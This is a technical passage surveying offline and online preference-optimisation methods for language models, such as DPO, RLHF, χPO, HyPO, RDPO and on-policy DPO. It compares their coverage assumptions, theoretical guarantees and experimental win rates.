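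Since online training uses more computation, Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal reverse KL divergence from the starting model. They used a separate "golden" preference model, which stood in for the true preferences, to measure each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline. In both kinds of training, the win rate rose with the KL and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in what they had learned. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the offline results came from a sweep over hyperparameters and the online results came from a single setting.

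Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Online data cover more varied responses | Not enough to explain the gap |
| The offline responses are of poor quality | Not enough to explain the gap |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | False: they were better at it, but wrote worse responses |
| Losses that contrast two responses cause the gap | The gap remained with another kind of loss |
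| A larger policy would close the gap | The gap remained |

In the first row, "coverage" means variety, so the result is not direct evidence against the theory of coverage. The coefficient in the theorems measures whether the data are plentiful where the policy puts its probability, and a very varied dataset can still contain little that resembles the policy's own output. The change to the data that did improve offline training in these experiments was generating the responses with a model close to the starting policy, which is the change one would choose based on the coefficient.

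The third row fits the earlier example of a policy that ranked A and B perfectly but wrote couplets 96% of the time.

Other work from 2024 also favoured online methods. Xu and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare their responses. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and 28% were ties. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues found that online methods have an advantage when the learned reward peaks at responses outside the preference data. Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation assumes the reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same data, without showing why it should.

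### One optimiser, two sources of responses

Comparisons between PPO and DPO change the optimiser as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues used DPO throughout to remove this difference. In their Pythia summarisation experiments, the offline run trained on the original human comparisons. For the online run, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, scored them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. Both runs used the same starting model, hyperparameters and number of training steps, and GPT-4o judged the results over three random seeds.

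Online training performed better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the margin stayed roughly the same on smaller fractions of the dataset. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues ran further experiments to test why this happens. Adding prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the online data but hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. The online and offline runs used the same regulariser, so Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the whole explanation is weak regularisation towards the reference model, which is what Song and colleagues' coverage argument would suggest.

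DPO's regulariser acts only through the responses in its training pairs. When those pairs come from a stored dataset, it doesn't constrain the policy on responses outside that dataset. It does act on the policy's own output when fresh pairs are sampled from the policy during training.

One of their own experiments suggests that the source of the responses matters a good deal. The summaries in the human comparisons came from many different policies. When they replaced these comparisons with pairs sampled from the starting model and had GPT-4o pick the winners, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same starting point. This agrees with the finding by Tang and colleagues that data close to the starting policy help offline training.

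A second round of online training, starting from the DPO policy, still helped. The reward model that scored the new summaries was trained only on the old ones, so coverage alone doesn't explain the improvement. The reward model must have been accurate often enough on summaries unlike those in its training data.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that a good reward model takes fewer comparisons to learn than a good policy. If they are right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

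They tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, so there was almost no planning ahead to learn. Online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. Computing this reward requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows that text can write it out. Online training gave no improvement, although a further pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so improvement was still possible.

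Both results match the prediction, but they also have other explanations. Short summaries make coverage far easier. If a hundred words are plausible under the model at each position, there are only 10,000 plausible two-word summaries, compared with 10⁴⁰ twenty-word summaries. The ROUGE-L reward is nearly impossible to learn for a post whose reference summary the reward model hasn't memorised, and online training with an inaccurate reward model should fail however hard judging is relative to writing.

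The gap stays constant at different dataset sizes, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to close only with unlimited data. They suggest that summarisation may need far more data than they had, and that the reward model may become more complex as the data grow. They could be right, but then neither a constant gap nor a shrinking one would count against the explanation.

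A better test would vary how hard responses are to judge while keeping their length fixed, or fill gaps in the data's coverage without changing the task. The experiment with pairs from the starting model is closest to the second option, and most of the first-round advantage disappeared in that experiment.

### Better responses in the stored data

In the online runs, the chosen summary was the best of 25, so it typically ranked in the top 4% of what the model could write. Part of the online advantage may therefore come from the chosen responses being better, and a fixed dataset could include such responses too.

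Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters for DPO. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, gathered five responses to each prompt, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows some of their results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The first score column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The others give scores for general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

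| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, low chosen over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| DPO, best chosen over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best chosen over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Supervised training on the best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
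| DPO, best chosen over the policy's own responses | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

Improving the quality of the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst raised it by 2.9. In a separate experiment, widening the quality gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised the win rate by at most 1.4 points.

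The last three rows bear on whether offline training has to be worse. Plain imitation of the best responses nearly matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Drawing the rejected responses from the current policy scored about a point higher on that test than using stored ones, but did worse on the other four. So in this setting, fixed data did as well as partly online data, or better. However, the chosen responses stayed fixed, so the policy had no chance to improve on them, unlike in the experiments by Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues.

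Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO in this form amounts to supervised training on the chosen responses, which they derive for small β. The AlpacaEval scores are consistent with this. But the stored rejected responses must contribute something, because DPO trained to prefer the best response over the worst scores 3 to 5 points higher than imitation on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

For ordinary DPO they give a formula in which the trained policy is proportional to

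π_ref(y) · ( π_chosen(y) / π_rejected(y) )^(1/β),

where π_rejected is the distribution of the losing responses. The formula assumes that the winner and loser in a pair are independent draws, which isn't how comparisons work. In the earlier example with exponentiated rewards of 1, 2 and 4, it gives the best response a probability of 0.67, while the true DPO optimum gives it 0.57. With a single pair per prompt, the ratio is infinite for the winner, zero for the loser and undefined for every other response. The case for good chosen responses therefore rests on the experiments.

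When the chosen responses were high-quality, taking a tenth of the rejected responses from the policy itself raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and taking a fifth did no better. TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2 points in these runs. When the chosen responses were low-quality, the same change raised the AlpacaEval score by less than 2 points.

Kim and colleagues found smaller effects with the same starting model. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several responses sampled from the starting model, again ranked by a reward model. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with responses sampled from the improved policy, produced a policy that beat the first round's in 52.1% of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 58.6%. Each round's gain could be noise if the test set was modest, since the standard error with a thousand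 comparisons is 1.6 points, but the combined gain is more convincing. UltraFeedback's original chosen responses may already have been good, leaving less to gain than in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

The paper uses a simplified problem to suggest when better sampling should matter. In it, a response is a single number, the policy is a bell curve and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. When the policy is far from the target, choosing the best of K samples makes the DPO loss more sharply curved and so easier to minimise. Close to the target, the curvature is at most three quarters of that under ordinary sampling, so part of the benefit disappears as the policy improves. But a bell curve gives every response some probability, so this model leaves out the problem of responses that never appear.

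### What one can measure on a given dataset

Someone who has trained a policy on a fixed dataset can run a few checks, but each one can't detect some kinds of failure.

The easiest check is to estimate the reverse KL from the reference model, using responses sampled from the policy. A large value means that the policy has shifted toward responses that the data may barely cover. A small value is less informative, because good and bad changes to the policy can produce the same KL. With a uniform reference model, a policy that gives A, B and the couplet probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a reverse KL of 0.20, and so does one that gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The policies that Tang and colleagues compared at equal KL likewise differed in quality. The sample can also miss rare responses. A response that the policy gives once in 10,000 draws has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000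 samples.

A second check is how likely the trained policy is to produce the stored responses. If the chosen responses have become less likely, probability has moved to text that nobody judged. Kim and colleagues found that many chosen responses became less likely in a real training run, although training on one pair alone made its chosen response more likely, as expected. They attribute the fall partly to similarities in meaning, which cause an update on one pair to change the probabilities of responses in others. But a fall doesn't show where the probability went. In Song and colleagues' example with shared features, the fall was the same whether the unseen response was good or bad. Four stored responses with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ each would together account for less than a billionth of the policy's output.

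Preference accuracy on the policy's own outputs is closer to what the theorems require. It is the fraction of response pairs sampled from the policy for which the implicit reward or the reward model agrees with people about which response is better. Unlike accuracy on stored pairs, this tests the learned reward on responses the policy produces. It still measures only the order of two responses. If A is the better response, reward differences of 0.01 and 10 give the same accuracy, but with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the resulting policies choose A 50.2% and 99.995% of the time, respectively. A low score can also be misleading, because if people prefer the better of two similar responses only 55% of the time, even the true reward can't agree with them more often than that. If a reward model trained on the original dataset replaces the people, the check measures only agreement between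 two learned rewards, which may share the same mistakes.

Finally, one can retrain with different weights on the pairs, for example by counting comparisons from one source twice. Under the ideal assumptions the weights make no difference, but in the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, changing them reversed the direction in which the policy moved. To interpret a change in the result, one needs to know how much the result varies between runs that differ only in random seed or in a random resampling of the records.

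A change beyond that level shows that some assumption fails, but not which one. The pooled raters described above would produce such a change even in a tabular class, where the policy class can't be the cause. The fitted policy predicts that B beats C 74.5% of the time when nearly all the weight is on comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but only about 51% of the time when it is on comparisons of A with B and of A with C.

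Stability under reweighting doesn't prove success either. In Song and colleagues' example, the dataset contains only one kind of pair, so every choice of weights leads to the same policy, even when the unseen response is the worst of the three.

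## Guarantees that assume less

The checks above can reveal that a dataset covers too little, but they can't supply the missing comparisons. To get a guarantee anyway, a developer has to change the training method, and every change has a drawback. Offline methods give up improvements that the data don't support. Other methods use extra computation to sample from the policy during training, and the most demanding ones need new comparisons from raters. All of these methods still assume some form of realizability. AuxDPO relaxes that assumption instead of the coverage assumption.

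### Planning for the least favourable reward

A pessimistic learner first finds all the rewards in the class that explain the recorded comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these rewards assigns to it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

In the sky example with a uniform reference model and β = 1, suppose B's reward is 0, A's is log 3, and the data show only that the reward of the couplet C is between −5 and 5. The least favourable value is −5, so the pessimistic policy gives C a probability of 0.0017 and splits the rest between A and B at three to one. This policy is optimal if C's true reward is −5, but if it is 5, the policy's value is 0.31, compared with an optimal value of 3.93.

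The guarantee has a short proof. Let V_r(π) be the policy's average reward under r, minus the average reward of the responses in the data. (The subtraction removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.) If the set contains the true reward r*, then for any comparison policy π_comp

V_r*(π̂) ≥ min_r V_r(π̂) ≥ min_r V_r(π_comp) ≥ V_r*(π_comp) − √( C(π_comp) · ε ).

The first step holds because the minimum is taken over a set of rewards that includes r*, and the second because π̂ has the best worst case. The last step is the change of measure, where ε is the largest average squared error that any reward in the set has on the data. This step applies only to the comparison policy, so the bound does not depend on how well the data cover π̂.

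According to Song and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues proved in 2023 that explicit pessimism makes single-policy coverage sufficient for learning from preferences, but the algorithm is computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. The difficulty is that the learner has to search all the networks that fit the comparisons for the worst reward, and repeat that search for every candidate policy.

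Several 2024 papers, including one by Fisch and colleagues, propose adding a supervised loss to DPO as a form of pessimism that takes less computation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can fail to achieve a single-policy guarantee unless the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its policies. Even the one-parameter class from Gopalan and colleagues' example isn't convex. The average of its policies for θ = 1 and θ = −1 is (0.378, 0.378, 0.245), but the only policy in the class that gives the first two responses equal probability is the uniform one.

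*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) extends pessimism to tasks with many steps in which the learner sees only one label per trajectory. Its algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two operations. It looks for a reward and a value function that fit the data but give the current policy a low value, and then shifts the policy towards actions that this value function favours. For H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap to the comparison policy is of order

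H² · √( C/n ),

up to logarithms, where C is the largest ratio for any state and action the comparison policy visits. Ren and Xie prove that no method can improve on the dependence on H and n, and they extend the upper bound to Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories. Besides realizability, they assume completeness: if one takes any value function in the class and works out what it implies one step earlier, the class must contain the result.

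Covering single steps can be much easier than covering whole trajectories. If each action in the data is chosen at random from two options at each of 30 steps, and the choices don't affect later states, C is at most 2, even though the probability of any particular trajectory is about one in a billion. This advantage depends on the total reward being a sum over steps. When a trajectory is rewarded only if every step succeeds, Ren and Xie show that an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories. The advantage also disappears for text, because the state contains everything written so far, so the ratio at the last token is the ratio for the whole response.

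### χPO: a penalty that matches the error

χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues introduced, achieves pessimism by changing one line of DPO. Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). DPO scores a response by β · log z, while χPO uses

β · (z + log z).

χPO also clips the difference between the two scores to [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true reward. The rest of the loss is the same.

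The additional z comes from a penalty on the χ² divergence from the reference model,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ (z − 1)² ] = ½ · ( C̄(π) − 1 ),

where C̄(π) is the average of z over the policy's own responses. It is a coverage coefficient too, but it uses the average ratio where C(π) uses the largest.

KL averages log z instead, so a huge ratio has little effect on it. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives a response once in a million draws and another policy gives it 9.5% of the time, the reverse KL is about 1, but C̄ is about 9,000.

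C̄ matters because it limits how much a reward error can grow when one moves from the data to the policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[ |Δ| ] = E_ref[ z · |Δ| ] ≤ √( C̄(π) · ε ),

where Δ is the reward error after subtracting its average under the reference model and ε is its average square there. Suppose π̂ maximises the average learned reward minus β · C̄(π). Then

J(π_comp) − J(π̂) ≤ √( C̄(π_comp) · ε ) + √( C̄(π̂) · ε ) + β · C̄(π_comp) − β · C̄(π̂).

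The learned policy's coverage appears twice, once as a possible error and once as a penalty. Whatever its size, the error exceeds the penalty by at most ε/(4β), so

J(π_comp) − J(π̂) ≤ √( C̄(π_comp) · ε ) + β · C̄(π_comp) + ε/(4β).

The only coverage term left in the guarantee is the comparison policy's. A KL penalty couldn't remove the others, because KL is at most log C̄, which grows too slowly to offset a square root.

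The difference is large in problems of realistic size. Suppose the learned reward for one response is 1 higher than for all the others, and β = 0.05. The table shows the probability of that response under the best policy for each penalty, calculated from the two formulas with unrestricted policies.

| Probability under the reference model | With the KL penalty | With the χ² and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|
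| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99998 | 0.0018 |
| 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.000018 |

If the learned advantage is wrong, the KL policy still chooses the response nearly every time, even in the last row, where the data contain almost no evidence about it. If the advantage is real, χPO misses most of the improvement in the last three rows. In general, χPO's target can raise a response's probability by a factor of order 1 + R/β, while KL alone can raise it by a factor as large as exp(R/β).

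For long text, the limit on each response is less restrictive than it looks. If good answers in many different wordings make up a tenth of the reference model's output, their combined probability can rise to nearly 1 without any ratio exceeding 10.

χPO keeps the KL term so that the DPO derivation still works. A χ² penalty alone can push the optimal probability of a response to exactly zero, and then the formula that recovers the reward from the policy no longer holds. Adding log z prevents this, because it falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero.

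Huang and colleagues prove that, with Bradley–Terry labels and responses from the reference model, χPO's gap in average reward is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √( C̄(π_comp) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V limits the differences between implicit rewards. With C̄ = 10, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and R = V = 1, a million comparisons give a gap of about 0.1, up to a constant. Pessimism doesn't remove the exponential factor for large rewards, which DPO's bounds also contain.

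The theorem assumes that Π contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty at the chosen β. This policy differs from DPO's optimum, but realizability is no easier to check for it. The best β also depends on C̄(π_comp), which nobody knows. A default β based only on n, R, V and the size of Π gives a bound with C̄ outside the square root.

In one constructed problem, χPO's gap falls like 1/√n, whereas DPO's falls only like 1/log n for any choice of β. With a million comparisons, these expressions are 0.001 and 0.07. Huang and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds:

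| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, where the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The results show that χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better than DPO does, but they don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO. The same β also means a stronger penalty in χPO, which may account for part of the difference.

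The ratio z is awkward to compute with when responses are long. If training raises the probability of each token from 0.8 to 0.9, a 100-token response becomes 130,000 times as likely, while log z is only 11.8. Clipping keeps the loss finite, but a record whose ratio is beyond the limit no longer contributes to the gradient.

The Bradley–Terry assumption matters too. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone for general preferences, which may contain cycles.

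### Imitating an expert with help from worse data

Pessimism can also help imitation when demonstrations are scarce. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner with a few state-action pairs from an expert and a large set of records from a worse policy. Those records show what each action leads to, even when the action was a poor choice.

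MILO first uses the large dataset to learn a model of how actions change the state. It then adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain, for example where the predictions of several networks trained on the same data differ. Finally, it runs candidate policies inside the learned model and picks the one whose behaviour is hardest to distinguish from the expert's, measured by the cost function in a given class that best separates the two.

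With costs between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, the expert's advantage over the learned policy is at most

8H² · E_expert[ min(u, 1) ] + 2H · √( log(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ),

where u is the uncertainty of the learned model, F is the class of cost functions and n is the number of expert records. The average of u runs only over situations that the expert visits, so the large dataset has to cover the expert and nothing else. Chang and colleagues assume realizability three times over, for the cost function, the dynamics and the expert's policy.

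With H = 100, a million cost functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 expert records, the second term is about 5.9 out of a maximum total cost of 100. Chang and colleagues compare MILO's bound with one for behaviour cloning that grows with H². Foster and colleagues' later bound for a deterministic expert has no H² factor and would be about 0.17 for a million policies, up to a constant. On present theory, MILO's bound is therefore better mainly when the expert randomises or the class of costs is far smaller than the class of policies.

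In the 2021 experiments, MILO beat behaviour cloning on all five simulated robots and came close to the expert on three. Chang and colleagues then replaced the large dataset with records from weaker policies, which they expected to cover the expert's behaviour less well.

| Robot | Original dataset | Policy about half as good | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
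| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Performance fell as the theory predicts, but very unevenly. Halving the policy's score ruined performance on the half-cheetah task and hardly affected it on the ant task. This may be because a policy's score is only a rough proxy for its coverage of the expert.

For language models, the first term of the bound is zero because the effect of choosing a token is known exactly. The method can therefore match the expert by generating text, without requiring further coverage. If the expert is π_chosen, however, the method targets the distribution of winning responses rather than the RLHF optimum.

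### Ratings in addition to comparisons

Ratings can help measure large reward differences, which are hard to estimate from wins and losses. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the learner also see g, the difference between the two responses' ratings.

Write d for the policy's implicit reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Their simplest method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating difference inside the DPO loss:

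−log σ( d − (β/β₁) · g ).

A smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. Another method, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a squared error:

−log σ(d) + (g − d)² / (2v),

where v is the variance of the ratings, which the analysis assumes are normally distributed around the true difference. It can also use records without ratings, by leaving out the second term.

For ML-RDPO, the loss of value is at most of order

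√( C_max · min( e^R · R², R² + v ) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

With R = 5 and v = 1, the minimum is 26 instead of about 3,700, so the number of comparisons required falls by a factor of about 140. At R = 10, the factor is about 22,000. RDPO's bound uses the smaller of the rating error and DPO's error, but only if β₁ reflects the ratio of the two.

The bounds still require the same coverage condition. C_max is the largest average ratio C̄ for any policy in the class, and the class must contain the optimal policy for every reward within the range. This makes sense in the sky example, because even a precise rating of A against B gives no information about C. Viano and colleagues prove versions that require coverage of only the optimal policy, but these need an added χ² term, which they found could make training numerically unstable.

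In the RDPO experiments, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons with other methods and came second or third in the other three. When up to 30% of the ratings were swapped between the two responses, its performance was almost unchanged at β₁ = 0.1 but fell quickly at β₁ = 0.025.

Part of RDPO's gain over DPO may come from a weaker KL penalty. RDPO adds the rating to the reward, so with accurate ratings and β = β₁ = 0.1, it has the same target as DPO at β = 0.05. Comparing the two methods at equal KL would separate this effect from the value of the ratings.

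### Sampling from the policy without new labels

RLHF draws responses from the policy during training, and Song and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.2 what this achieves. They assume that the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′ and that its average squared error on the reference model's responses is at most ε. The loss of value is then of order

C_loc · √ε,

where C_loc is the local coverage coefficient for policies within a reverse KL of 2R′/β.

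The radius follows from comparing the RLHF policy with the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the policy that maximises the RLHF objective must satisfy

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂].

The two averages differ by at most 2R′, so the KL is at most 2R′/β. The rest of the proof is the same as for DPO, with the local coefficient in place of the global one.

This argument doesn't require the policy class to contain the unrestricted optimum. If the class contains the reference model and the optimiser finds the maximum, the argument bounds how far the policy learned by RLHF can fall short of the best policy in the class. The reward model still has to be close to the true reward on the data.

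Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage isn't enough for RLHF, because a policy with a small KL can still have exponentially large ratios. The KL column in the χPO table illustrates this. A reward error on a one-in-a-million response hardly affects ε or the coverage of a good comparison policy, but it can lead the RLHF policy to produce that response most of the time.

HyPO, the hybrid algorithm that Song and colleagues propose, gives DPO the same kind of control without a reward model. Each training step has two parts. The first computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored comparisons. The second samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate its reverse KL from the reference model. The algorithm then minimises

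DPO loss + λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

The samples need no labels, since the KL depends only on the two models' probabilities. The local-coverage guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method that excludes every policy beyond the radius 2R′/β. In practice R′ is unknown, so developers have to tune λ.

In the original sky example, the reference model never writes couplets, so giving them any probability makes the KL infinite. HyPO with a very small λ therefore returns the optimum, (0.75, 0.25, 0). With a uniform reference model, it returns about (0.48, 0.16, 0.36), the policy closest to the reference model among those that minimise the DPO loss. C gains probability although nobody judged it, and if its reward is −5, the policy's value is −1.38, slightly below the reference model's −1.30. HyPO limits how far a policy can move from the reference model, but it isn't pessimistic about responses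 the reference model produces that are missing from the data.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

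HyPO's lower KL is expected, because HyPO penalises KL directly. Its higher win rate is better evidence that the additional KL in DPO was harmful. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO on this task, but it requires training a reward model and a value network. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the model before training.

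A KL of 49 is still too large for the theorem's coverage bound to be useful. KL is the average of log z, so the largest ratio must be at least e^49, or about 2 × 10²¹. The experiment does support controlling the KL on the policy's own samples.

### Collecting new comparisons

If raters can judge new responses during training, coverage can improve as the policy does. Kim and colleagues, who also proved the lower bound for offline learners, presented this coverage improvement principle at ICML 2026. Each batch of comparisons brings the policy closer to the target. The next batch comes from that better policy, so it contains more of the responses that matter, and the same number of labels reduces the error further.

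Their algorithm is ordinary DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates n pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to this batch. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the target weights θ*, and let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance. After the next round, with high probability, the distance satisfies

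(new r)² ≤ A · C(r) / n,

where A depends on the features, the range of the rewards and, logarithmically, on n.

The following figures use the crude bound C(r) ≤ e^(2r), a starting distance of 5 and A/n = 0.0002.

| Policy | Distance from the target | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 22,000 |
| After round 1 | 2.1 | 67 |
| After round 2 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| After round 3 | 0.016 | 1.03 |
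| After round 4 | 0.014 | 1.03 |

By the fourth round, the poor coverage of the starting policy no longer matters. According to the same formula, an offline learner with four batches from the starting policy would still be at a distance of about 1.05 and would need more than 21,000 batches to reach 0.014.

The first batch has to be large enough for the argument to work. With one sixth as many comparisons, the bound after round 1 would be 5.1, which is no better than the starting distance. Kim and colleagues describe this threshold as inevitable, in line with the earlier lower bounds for learners that can collect new data.

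Above the threshold, they prove that after K rounds the reverse KL from the target is at most the larger of two terms. One falls like 1/n without the starting coverage as a factor, and the other shrinks exponentially with K. To reach a distance e from the target, with the initial distance at most R, on-policy DPO needs on the order of

max( R²/e², C(R) · log(R/e) )

comparisons in total, while an offline learner needs C(R)/e². With R = 5, e = 0.01 and C(R) = 1,000,000, that is about 6 million compared with 10 billion, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

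The ignored constants are large. With ten features, the most favourable feature variation and β = 0.2, A is at least 7 million, so the batches in the table would each contain more than 35 billion comparisons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one of the factors is crude. The theorem explains why the error can fall so quickly, but developers can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

It also makes strong assumptions. As in the lower bound for offline learners, the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the target policy must belong to a linear softmax class defined by weights on known features. The features must vary in every direction under the target policy, and coverage must change fairly regularly with distance. If the class doesn't contain the target, an additional error remains. If the labeller has the wrong preferences, the policy converges to those preferences.

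The loss has to use the original reference model in every round. If each round uses the previous policy instead, the rewards accumulate. In the sky example, the odds of A against B would be 3 to 1 after one round and 243 to 1 after five. Kim and colleagues make this criticism of REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in a reward model's scores. REBEL's AlpacaEval 2 score did fall from 43.8% in the third round to 42.9% in the fifth.

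Another variant does not depend on the starting coverage and needs only two rounds. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make the features as informative as possible. It then needs on the order of d · R²/e² comparisons for d features, though e here measures error only in directions that matter to the target policy. Designing the fixed distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt over all its possible responses. With 10^470 possible responses, this is infeasible unless the features allow a shortcut. Raters might also have to compare texts that no reasonable model would produce.

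The experiments used reward models rather than people to label preferences. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%, but offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA (57.2% compared with 55.5%). On summarisation with Pythia-1.4B, on-policy DPO stayed ahead for five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving after one pass through the first round's data.

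These results are consistent with the principle but don't isolate its effect. In the summarisation test, the on-policy runs received fresh labels in every round and so learned from more comparisons than the offline run. A stronger test would give the offline run the same total number of labelled pairs, all sampled from the starting policy.

### Requirements side by side

The table leaves out the Bradley–Terry model, which the analyses above assume whenever a method learns from comparisons. MILO uses no comparisons, and OPAC needs the model only when its labels are trajectory comparisons rather than scores.

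| Method | Coverage needed | Class assumption | New samples from the policy? | New labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism over a set of rewards | Comparison policy | Reward class contains the true reward | Not in principle | No |
| OPAC | Comparison policy, at every step | True reward in the class; value class complete | No | No |
| χPO | Comparison policy, by average ratio | Policy class contains the optimum for the combined penalty; bounded implicit rewards | No | No |
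| MILO | Expert | Classes contain the cost, the dynamics and the expert | Only inside the learned model | No, but needs demonstrations |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO | Every policy in the class | Policy class contains the optimum for every bounded reward | No | Ratings of the stored responses |
| RLHF (Theorem 4.2) | Policies near the reference model | Bounded reward model, accurate on the reference model's responses | Yes | No |
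| HyPO, with an exact KL limit | Policies near the reference model | Implicit reward accurate on the reference model's responses | Yes | No |
| On-policy DPO | Enough for the first batch to improve the policy | Linear softmax class that contains the target | Yes | Yes, every round |
| Two-round design | None from the starting policy | Linear softmax class that contains the target | Yes, plus designed responses | Yes, in both rounds |
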